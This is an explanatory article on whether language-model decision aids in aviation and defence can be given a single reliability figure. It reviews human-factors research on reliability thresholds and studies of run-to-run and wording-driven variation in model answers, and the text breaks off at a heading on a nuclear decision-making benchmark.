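# How reliable is a language-model decision aid whose answers change with wording and from run to run?

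## What a reliability figure meant for automated decision aids

An automated decision aid gives a human operator an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the operator. Examples include cockpit alerts that warn of nearby aircraft and systems that help soldiers tell friend from foe. Researchers who study how people work with such aids, many of them in aviation and military laboratories, have usually described an aid by a single number, its reliability, which is how often it is correct. They have also found that people may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70%. Developers have recently begun to build decision aids from large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose. A language model can change its assessment when someone rewords the question or asks it again, so it is unclear what a single reliability figure would describe.

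Suppose a watch officer has a report on an unidentified vessel that has switched off its transponder, turned toward an ongoing naval exercise, and ignored two radio calls. The officer asks a language-model aid, "Does this vessel pose a threat to the exercise?" and the aid answers that it probably does. A minute later, the officer types "Assess whether this vessel is a threat to the exercise" and the aid answers that the evidence does not support treating it as one. The case (the situation, with its facts held fixed) is the same, and a competent person would answer both wordings alike. The manual gives the aid's reliability as 80%, but the officer cannot tell whether that is the rate for the first wording, the rate for the second, or an average over vessels and questions that somebody else chose.

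This invented example shows a real difficulty that could hardly have come up in the research that established what reliability figures mean.

### Share correct, hits and false alarms

An aid that sorts situations into two classes, such as "conflict" and "no conflict", can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can raise an alert when there is something to detect (a hit) or stay silent when there is nothing (a correct rejection). It can also stay silent when it should have alerted (a miss) or alert over nothing (a false alarm). Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, define reliability as the share of all these occasions on which the aid was right:

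reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / (hits + correct rejections + misses + false alarms)

The weakness of this number is that it depends on how often there is something to detect. If only one flight in a hundred runs into trouble, an alarm with a cut wire is 99% reliable. Researchers therefore report two further rates. The hit rate is the share of real events that the aid detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events on which it alerts anyway. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with telling a signal from noise, combines the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"). Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the formula:

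d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the aid does no better than chance, and a d′ of 5 is close to perfect. The formula assumes that the evidence for events and for non-events follows normal curves with the same spread. If so, d′ stays the same when a designer sets the aid to alert on weaker or stronger evidence.

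An aid from a real experiment shows how the two measures relate. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots watch a traffic display while they did a tracking task that stood in for flying. In one condition 80 aircraft appeared, 46 of them on a conflicting course, and the alert behaved like this:

| | Conflict | No conflict |
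|---|---|---|
| Alert | 36 | 10 |
| No alert | 10 | 24 |

The aid was right on 36 + 24 = 60 of 80 occasions, so its reliability was 75%. Its hit rate was 36/46, or 0.78, and its false-alarm rate was 10/34, or 0.29. The corresponding z values are 0.78 and −0.54, which give a d′ of about 1.32 (Wickens and Colcombe report 1.33).

Rein and colleagues list another aid, from a 2003 detection experiment, that was correct 95% of the time. But its hit rate was 40% and its false-alarm rate 3%, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. Its reliability is twenty points higher than the first aid's, but the two are fairly close in their ability to tell events from non-events. The second aid looks so much better mainly because events were rare in its test.

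The choice of which occasions to count can change the figure even more. The Conflict Probe is software that warns US air traffic controllers, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft may come too close. Engineers ran it on recorded traffic containing about 17,000 "encounters", pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. When Rein and colleagues gave the software generous credit for not alerting controllers to harmless pairs, its reliability was above 72%. When they gave no such credit, it was below 39%. They concluded that someone with operational knowledge has to decide which encounters belong in the test before the percentage means anything to a controller.

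### Reliability as something the experimenter chose

In most of the experiments behind the reliability threshold, the experimenters set the aid's reliability rather than measuring it. They scripted which trials the aid would get right and which it would get wrong, then observed what people did.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. On half of 80 trials the gauge went out of its permitted range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were correct on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. One of these imperfect aids detected all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students in these last two groups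 knew in advance that their aid was imperfect and which way it tended to err.

Students without an aid detected failures with an average d′ of 3.03. The average was 3.20 with the perfect aid, 2.61 with the 60% reliable aid that missed failures, and 2.04 with the 60% reliable aid that raised false alarms. The false-alarm group did significantly worse than both the unaided group and the group whose aid missed failures, while the difference between those two groups could have been due to chance. So two aids with the same reliability figure had different effects on the people who used them.

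Dixon and colleagues explain the difference by separating compliance, which is how readily an operator acts when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is how far an operator trusts that nothing is wrong when no alert sounds. Misses mostly reduce reliance. False alarms reduced both, so students kept checking the gauge even while the alarm was quiet. Other studies disagree about which error does more harm. Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots tracked better when the alert leaned toward false alarms, and concluded that a miss-prone setting does more harm. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations*, a dissertation on the same kind of cockpit display, found instead that tracking and memory were worse with more false alarms. All of these experiments came from the University of Illinois, so differences between laboratories probably don't explain the disagreement.

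Scripting an aid's errors is a sound way to learn how people respond to a given level of reliability. It does not show how to establish a real aid's reliability, or whether one figure can describe it, because the experimenters choose the figure in advance and write the script to match.

### The 70% threshold

The best-known result of this research is a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. According to Rein and colleagues, it included only studies that let operators see the same raw data as the aid, had a condition without the aid, and reported enough to calculate reliability. Participants also had to know, from training or from being told, that the aid made mistakes. Rein and colleagues count 16 such studies (the synthesis's own abstract gives 20), which yielded 35 comparisons between people with an aid and people without one.

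Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. In a few studies that tested several levels of reliability, an aid could score +2 if it was significantly better than another aid that already scored +1, or −2 if it was significantly worse than one that already scored −1. They then fitted a straight line to predict the scores from reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), below which an aid was more likely to hurt than to help.

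Later in 2007, Wickens and Colcombe cited the synthesis but put the threshold at around 0.75 and gave the matching d′ as 1.35. The two values match exactly only for an aid that detects 75% of events and raises false alarms on 25% of non-events, since z(0.75) − z(0.25) = 1.35. The 95%-correct aid described above has a d′ only slightly above 1.35, although its reliability is far above 0.75. Anyone who quotes the threshold for a new aid should therefore say which measure they mean.

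Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with a stricter method. Significance depends on how many people took part as well as on how much the aid changed their performance, so they replaced the scores with effect sizes: the difference between aided and unaided performance, divided by the spread of the data. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, some because the unaided condition was not really comparable and others because they had reported too little, and they added three. That left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The fitted line was

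effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 0.65. The estimate is close to 0.70, and people sometimes take it as confirmation. The uncertainty around it is much larger, though. When Rein and colleagues resampled their data a million times, the 95% interval for the crossing ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained about a quarter of the variation in effect sizes. Hit rate and the share of alerts that were genuine showed no dependable relation to performance, and the apparent relation with false-alarm rate reversed its direction when they removed four influential data points.

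The individual comparisons varied widely around the line, even at similar levels of reliability. At 67% reliability, an aid for an artificial visual search task produced a very large benefit, with an effect size of 3.23, while an aid for certified air traffic controllers produced almost no benefit (0.07). At 64%, aids for people operating a simulated drone did moderate harm, with effect sizes between −0.42 and −0.78.

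Rein and colleagues are the most useful critics of a single cut-off because they set out to find one. Only two of their 12 studies contained any negative effects, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. One of the two is the 2007 journal version of the experiment with the gauge and the joystick. Rein and colleagues write that without those two studies there would be no crossing to calculate. They add that the effect of reliability may differ systematically with the task, the people doing it and how much else those people have to do. They advised their own agency to find a criterion specific to air traffic control.

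### Why the threshold moves

The threshold compares a person using the aid with the same kind of person working alone, not the aid with the person. It therefore depends on how well the person does unaided and on what the person does when the aid disagrees.

Bartlett and McCarley set out several strategies that make it easy to calculate how an aid's benefit depends on the operator's unaided accuracy. In one, the operator settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. Suppose the aid has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25% (a d′ of 1.35), and the operator has no bias toward either answer. Using the aid would lower an operator's d′ from 3.0, about that of the unaided students in the gauge experiment, to 2.0, but would raise a d′ of 0.5 to 0.9. Under this strategy, the pair's share of correct answers is the average of the operator's and the aid's, so the aid helps only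 if it is more accurate than the operator alone.

At the other extreme is an operator who weighs the two judgments ideally, giving each the weight its sensitivity deserves. The sensitivity of the pair is then

d′ (pair) = √(d′ (operator)² + d′ (aid)²)

which comes to 3.3 for the skilled operator and 1.4 for the weak one. For these operators there is no threshold, because any aid better than chance adds something. The ideal is demanding. It requires the aid to show how strong its evidence is instead of giving a bare yes or no, and it requires the errors of operator and aid to be independent of each other.

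People seem to use decision aids inefficiently. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, when the dominant colour made up 52% of the dots. Participants had help from an aid that was 93% reliable. Their performance with the aid was well short of the ideal, and of the seven strategies compared in the study, it came closest to the two least efficient. An aid can be far above any proposed reliability threshold and still help people much less than its reliability would allow.

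The threshold also depends on workload. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for system failures. Some had a perfect alert for the failures, some had no alert, and the rest had an alert described as 60% reliable, which was prone either to misses or to false alarms. When little else was going on, every group detected every failure, and pilots with the 60% alerts responded in a little over 3 seconds, against about 7 for those without an alert. When a failure occurred while pilots were inspecting a target, those without an alert detected 92% of failures, those with the miss-prone alert 58%, and those with the alert prone to false alarms 42%. A 60% aid was therefore above the threshold in quiet periods and well below it in busy ones, for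 the same pilots on the same flights. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the exact percentages are rough, but the difference between quiet and busy periods was statistically clear.

An aid whose reliability falls below the threshold is dangerous as well as wasteful, because people may not stop using it. They depend on an aid less as its reliability declines, but Wickens and Colcombe note that they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

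### When reliability changes over time

Researchers usually, but not always, treated reliability as fixed. Colcombe comes close to this view when she writes that an aid's sensitivity is "typically static", while designers can adjust how readily it alerts. But she also points out that a collision warning becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts, since winds shift and pilots change course. Some researchers specifically studied changes in reliability.

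In a classic 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, forty people supervised an automated monitoring system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some of them and alternated between higher and lower for the others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures efficiently under either condition. The researchers took the results as the first empirical evidence that automation-induced "complacency" affects performance, meaning that people who are busy with something else stop scrutinizing an aid that has behaved the same way for long enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that experts show the same complacency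 as novices and that simple practice does not remove it.

The 1993 result is weak evidence that variation in a language model's answers keeps operators alert. In the experiment, reliability changed over time, and each person experienced both the good and the bad periods. When a language model's answer depends on the wording, an operator who asks once sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

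*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) re-analyses data from 60 people to find how large a loss of reliability has to be before people report a failure. They monitored an aid whose reliability began at 75% or 90% and then, without notice, stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10%. Here too the experimenters set the reliability before and after the loss, and the aid had one reliability at any given moment.

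### What a single figure takes for granted

For one figure to describe what an operator will actually get from an aid, four things have to hold, at least approximately:

- The same input gives the same output. An alarm with a fixed rule sounds whenever the gauge passes 6,300, however often someone repeats the test.
- Wording does not matter. In the experiments above the question never arose, because the aid read a gauge or a radar track and the operator did not ask it anything.
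- Every operator faces the same aid. Two pilots with the same display and the same traffic get the same alerts.
- The aid does not change after testing. The figure in the manual belongs to the system that is now in use.

None of these was perfectly true of working systems. Engineers adjusted the Conflict Probe's settings and algorithms to improve it, for instance, and each adjustment required new figures. But engineers made such changes deliberately and could record them.

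When the assumptions fail, an average can hide large differences in performance. Suppose an aid is correct 95% of the time for operators who phrase their questions one way and 65% of the time for those who phrase them another way. With equal numbers of each, its reliability figure is 80%, but no operator experiences that rate, and half of them are working with an aid below the 70% line. An average can also hide how much answers vary between attempts. One 80% aid might be right every time on four cases in five and wrong every time on the fifth. Another might have an 80% chance of being right on every case, independently at each attempt. If the answer is a plain yes or no, the first aid always gives the same answer to the same question, while the second gives different answers in 32% of pairs of attempts (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

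### How a language model produces an answer

A language model can violate all four assumptions because of how it generates text. Its input, called a prompt, consists of the operator's question and everything the software sends with it, such as standing instructions, retrieved documents and earlier messages. From the prompt, the model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Suppose the model gives "hostile" a probability of 0.6 and "neutral" 0.4 at the word that decides the answer. At a temperature of 1, the software uses those probabilities unchanged, so two runs (two answers to one wording of one case) will disagree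 48% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31. At zero, the software always takes the most probable word, so in principle every run gives "hostile". This removes run-to-run variability, the change in answers when the input is identical, but not prompt sensitivity, the change in answers between equivalent wordings. If a second wording shifts the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, every run at temperature zero gives "neutral".

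### Language-model aids in defence

Armed forces have started to try out aids of this kind. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe one for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures by comparing them with a technical manual. The system runs offline, retrieves passages from the manual, and leaves the decision to the analyst. In a first pilot study it answered 8 of 10 multiple-choice questions on the doctrine correctly, the same score as four human analysts, and took 7.1 minutes against their average of 26.5. Dantas and colleagues present this as a feasibility study, and analysts have yet to work with the aid in a test. Ten questions are also too few for a useful reliability figure. A score of 8 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the true rate could be above or below any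 of the thresholds discussed above. The design of the prompt matters more than this score. Besides the analyst's question and the retrieved passages, the prompt can contain up to 100 earlier turns of the conversation and up to 15 rules that the software has compiled from users' feedback. In one trial a reviewer's complaint about layout became a standing rule and changed the format of later answers. Two analysts who type the same question may therefore submit different prompts, and the aid they use may have changed since it was tested.

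## Finding what can change a language model's answer

The Brazilian aid can answer the same typed question differently for two analysts because its software adds different material to their prompts. A model's answer can change for other reasons too, and anyone who has to test an aid or vouch for it should start by listing them all. The list should cover everything that can change the answer while the facts of the case stay the same, and it should say how each source of variation shows itself. Most aids will have these five:

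| Source of variation | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The identical prompt gets different answers, even seconds apart. Most of the differences disappear at temperature zero. |
| Arithmetic | The identical prompt still gets different answers now and then at temperature zero, usually on a server that handles many requests at once. |
| Wording, format, typing errors, order of options | Operators who ask the same thing in different ways get different answers, though each may get the same answer every time they repeat their own question. |
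| Surroundings: system instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents | The same typed question gets different answers for different operators, or at different points in a conversation. |
| A changed model version | Answers from before a certain date agree with each other, and so do answers from after it, but the two sets differ. |

A single changed answer is rarely enough to identify its cause. The watch officer who got two assessments a minute apart had reworded the question, but sampling alone could have reversed the assessment. Someone would have to submit each wording several times to tell the two causes apart.

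### Near-ties and sampling

All five sources have their greatest effect when two possible answers are nearly tied. The model calculates a score for every candidate word, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If only two candidates matter, their probabilities depend on nothing but the gap between their scores:

probability of the leading candidate = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

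Suppose the model gives "hostile" a probability of 0.55 and "not hostile" 0.45 at the point where its answer is settled. The gap between their scores (logits) is then 0.2. If a small change in the prompt lowers the gap by 0.3, the probability of "hostile" falls to 0.475 and "not hostile" becomes the more likely answer. If the model had given "hostile" 0.99, the gap would have been 4.6, and the same change would have lowered the probability only to 0.987. An answer with a wide gap can still be wrong, and it can still change, because a new instruction or a new model version can move the scores by far more than 0.3.

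Sampling can change the answer even when the prompt stays the same. At a temperature of 1, two runs disagree 49.5% of the time, and three operators who each ask once all get the same answer only about 26% of the time. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, two runs would disagree only 2% of the time. With the original, closer probabilities, lowering the temperature helps only a little. Dividing the gap of 0.2 by a temperature of 0.2 increases it to 1.0 and raises the probability of "hostile" to 0.73, but two runs still disagree 39% of the time. At a temperature of zero, all runs agree, but repeated runs no longer show that the model gave the opposite answer a probability of 0.45.

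Average scores can hide these changes in individual answers. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, the developers ran each model three times on each benchmark and changed only the seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. Almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its scores had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. A large test would be expected to give steady scores even if individual answers changed from run to run. For example, the aid that is right 80% of the time and contradicts itself in 32% of pairs of attempts would have an overall score on a 10,000-question test that typically moved by only 0.4 points between runs.

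### Arithmetic at temperature zero

On many services, runs can differ even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

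*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation between runs mainly to changes in the number of other people using the service. A server processes requests together in batches, and its numerical software chooses an order of addition to suit the size of the batch. The operator's question therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic as the number of users changes. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's conclusion that this affects nearly all language-model services, whatever type of processor they use. Many engineers had blamed graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once and finish them in no fixed order, but the post shows that repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026)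 also lists a lesser cause, which is that some numerical libraries gain speed from operations whose order does depend on timing.

The resulting differences are tiny, and they matter only at near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-word choices that a small model made when processing each text alone with those it made when processing the text in a batch of 32. Batching changed the top choice 62 times, or 0.19% of the time. All 62 changes fell among the 4.3% of choices in which the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, a split of about 51 to 49 or closer. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

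In the example of 0.55 against 0.45, where the gap is 0.2, the choice would not have changed in that test, but it might in bfloat16, a coarser number format common in deployed models. In a further comparison, batching changed 45 choices in the original format, 320 in bfloat16 and none in a format with twice as many bits. In bfloat16 the gap moved by 0.375 or more at about one choice in a thousand. The length of the input also mattered. With batches of 16, batching changed the scores at about 54% of choices when the input was 384 word fragments long and at none when it was 512 long, so someone who tested only at 512 would conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable.

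Even a rate of 0.19% per word can change an answer, because an answer has many words and each one becomes part of the input for those that follow. If one run begins "The vessel's silence suggests" and another begins "The vessel's silence may", the two can end in different assessments. Before applying a remedy, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between a run alone and a run in a batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and type of GPUs can also alter responses, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. Many of the differences are harmless, since the conclusion may well stay the same if "that" replaces "the".

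*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the probabilities that models assign to candidate words vary from run to run. The researchers took ten questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and ran each one 50 times in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor. For about 90% of the candidate words they tracked, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and for roughly 1% the variation reached 5%. Most of the steady candidates had a probability close to zero. Variation was substantial for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and negligible near 0 or 1. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts throughout, so softmax explains the difference, just as it kept the 0.99 stable in the earlier example.

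The pattern was much the same for every model and processor, and for versions of one model that ranged from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that a tester might use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how prone an aid's answers are to change, instead of repeating the run many times. They have not yet shown that such an estimate predicts how often answers change. They used only English exam questions and ran each model on a single processor.

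The two studies disagree about batch size. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with larger batches, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost the same amount of variation with batches of 2 and 64. Until someone resolves this, it is safest to measure the variation on the equipment and under the load that operators will have. A model that shows this variation on a shared server may show none on its own computer, handling one request at a time.

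### Why equivalent wordings can lead to different answers

A person who reads two equivalent questions quickly forgets the exact words and keeps the meaning. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the opposite happens inside language models, at least small ones.

A language model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them through a series of layers. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. If the model were discarding differences of wording, this distance would shrink from layer to layer. In ResNet, an image classifier, the distance between pictures of the same kind of object does shrink through most of the stages.

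Liu and Chu connect this distance to the answer with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as roughly linear over small changes. It gives an upper limit:

change in log-probability of the correct answer ≤ size of gradient × distance between hidden states

The gradient measures how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in the hidden state. If the gradient were 0.01 and the distance 70, the log-probability could change by up to 0.7, enough to raise a probability from 0.45 to about 0.9. In the experiments, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance grew enough that this upper limit still rose.

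A high limit shows only that a large change is possible, and the linear approximation becomes less reliable as the distance grows. Two other results support the account. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. Within each family of models, those with a higher limit also tended to score worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. The experiments combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each dataset, in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. They covered only the next word, so they provide little evidence about how a long answer develops.

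Liu and Chu also found that typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting slips such as stray punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This is probably because models process text as familiar fragments of words. "Vessle" breaks into different fragments from "vessel", while a sentence with one synonym swapped in keeps most of its fragments. In nearly all the models, the template around a question accounted for more of the variation in scores than the question did. This variation does not necessarily change the probabilities, because a template that raised every candidate's score equally would leave them the same.

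### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured what such changes do to accuracy, and included two large commercial models. The researchers, nearly all of whom worked at Meta, took standard benchmarks and altered the questions in ways that should leave the correct answer alone. They used four groups of changes:

- **Word-level:** typing errors, extra spaces, missing function words such as "the", and words split in two or run together.
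- **Padding:** spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation:** an added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** rewrites by another language model, GPT-4o, that changed the vocabulary, the syntax or whatever it liked.

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the change that lowered accuracy most in its group, not the average change.

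| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
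| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Runs of extra spaces caused Claude Opus 4.5's 6.49-point drop. Typing errors lowered its score by 4.28 points, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19. The default setting gave every word a 50% chance of a typing error, which is far more errors than most operators would make. Paraphrasing seems to have done almost no harm except to GPT-5, and it raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points. But GPT-4o wrote tidy paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that these may have made the questions easier by standardizing the language. A hurried operator's rewording might do more harm.

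Small changes can also add up. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by as much as 45%. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but hardly more robust. Its average loss on the three most damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38. Romanou and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models' scores changed with the order of multiple-choice options. An aid that chooses from a list such as "hostile, neutral, friendly" may have the same weakness.

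A drop in average accuracy understates how many answers change. If rewording turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 4.6% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although nearly one answer in ten is different. Romanou and colleagues therefore also scored every answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and split the total variance into two parts. The first part reflects how much questions differ in their average score across all the changes, which indicates how difficult each question is for the model. The second reflects how much the score for a single question varies from one change to another.

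The second part made up about half the total for most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and somewhat more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It could be half, for example, for an aid that is correct 80% of the time. Such an aid might be right under every wording in 64% of cases and wrong under every wording in 4%. In the remaining 32%, it would be right for half the wordings and wrong for the rest, so whether the operator got a correct answer would depend on how they worded the question.

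These shares are probably too high as estimates of the effect of wording alone. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question only once per model, so any run-to-run variability counts as an effect of the change. They acknowledge this and call the figure an upper bound. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which should keep the excess small, though the batching experiments show that it may not be zero. For creative tasks, where models have more freedom, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output to chance in sampling within a single model. Multiple-choice questions leave less room for chance, so that range is only a rough guide to the error here.

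The share also depends on which changes the researchers chose, and a harsher set would have raised it. But scoring answers only as right or wrong misses cases where a model swaps one wrong answer for another, such as "neutral" for "friendly", and the difference between those mistakes may matter a lot to an operator.

More runs can separate the effect of sampling from the effect of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) submits one wording with ten different seeds to measure sampling, then submits 30 wordings at temperature zero to measure the effect of the prompt. When refusals leave fewer than two valid responses, the study records the variation as undefined instead of zero. This precaution is useful for decision aids because an aid that always refuses would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

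### Deciding whether two wordings are equivalent

All these measurements assume that the altered question still has the same answer. Romanou and colleagues defined a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. To check the four riskiest word-level changes, they had three experts judge a sample of the altered questions and a language model judge 2,400. The model found five failures. In one kind of failure, splitting the phrase "greater than" changed the logic of the question.

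The definition works well for exam questions, which come with an answer key. Many of the cases that an aid has to assess have no answer key, and similar wording is a poor guide to whether two versions mean the same thing. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing without sharing a word, while deleting "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are equivalent only if the reader already knows that the club was a nightclub.

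The practical test for a decision aid is whether a competent person with the same facts would give the same answer to both wordings. The table applies this test to the officer's question, "Does this vessel pose a threat to the exercise?"

| New wording | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|
| "Assess whether this vessel is a threat to the exercise." | Yes. It asks for the same judgment. |
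| "Dose this vessel pose a threat to the exercise?" | Yes. Any reader would recognize the slip. |
| "Does this vessel, which ignored two radio calls, pose a threat to the exercise?" | Yes, if the report already mentions the calls. The wording adds emphasis but no facts. |
| "Does this vessel, which has reported engine failure, pose a threat to the exercise?" | Not necessarily. The new fact suggests an innocent explanation. |
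| "Could this vessel conceivably pose a threat to the exercise?" | Not necessarily. It asks what is possible, not what is likely. |

It is harder to say whether an added persona should change the answer. Telling a model to answer as a cautious officer should not affect its answer to a chemistry question. But a human officer given the same instruction might reasonably answer differently on a borderline threat assessment, so a tester should not automatically count a change there as an error.

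*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what should stay constant across wordings: the task, any inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. A tester can check these first, then ask several people who know the job whether the remaining pairs of wordings mean the same thing. These judges should not see the aid's answers, because they might excuse a reversal by finding a difference in meaning. If they disagree about a pair, it is better to leave it out. Pairs that fail can still be used to test whether the aid changes its answer when it should, provided the judges agree on how the answer should change. This test is needed because an aid that called every vessel hostile would pass any test of consistency.

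### Surroundings

The operator's question may be a small part of what the model receives. The persona tests in Brittlebench give some indication of how much the rest can affect accuracy. A persona lowered the accuracy of the smallest Llama model by 14.8 points, GPT-5's by 4.0 and Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.0. Romanou and colleagues note that real prompts can contain more complex mixtures of noise, ambiguity and earlier conversation than those they tested, so these figures may not apply to a long working session.

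Earlier conversation can change an answer because the aid's previous answers become part of the next prompt. If the aid has already called a vessel hostile, the prompt contains that word when the operator asks again, which might tip a nearly tied assessment toward "hostile". Repeating a question in the same conversation is therefore not a second run in the sense used here, because the input has changed.

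Retrieved documents can also change the answer. An aid that searches a manual may find different passages for "vessel" and "ship", so rewording a question can affect the answer both directly and through the passages retrieved. The assessment should change if a newly added report shows that the vessel belongs to an ally, but not if the search only returned the same passages in a different order. To tell which has happened, a tester needs a record of the complete prompt, including everything the software added.

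### A changed model version

A new model version recalculates every score, so narrow gaps between scores can reverse even when the new model is better on average. Suppose an aid's accuracy on a fixed set of cases rises from 80% to 82% after an update. The new version could have corrected 2% of cases and left the rest alone, or it could have corrected all of the old mistakes and made new ones in 18% of cases, so that 38% changed between right and wrong.

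Operators may not know when a model has been updated. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research on detecting when a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise version of a model. The bfloat16 results show that a change of number format alone can matter. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, warns that variation due to versions and time is systematic drift but looks like noise in answers from a single period. Averaging more runs reduces sampling noise, but it cannot correct for a model change during the test. Each logged answer therefore needs a date and the most exact version identifier the provider supplies.

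## How often answers change in crisis and other judgment tasks

Most of the measurements described so far come from exam questions with an answer key. The watch officer's question about the vessel requires a judgment on incomplete evidence, and competent officers might disagree about it. Researchers have begun to measure how much language models' answers vary on such questions, and have found anything from near-perfect agreement to frequent reversals, depending on the task and the model.

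### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

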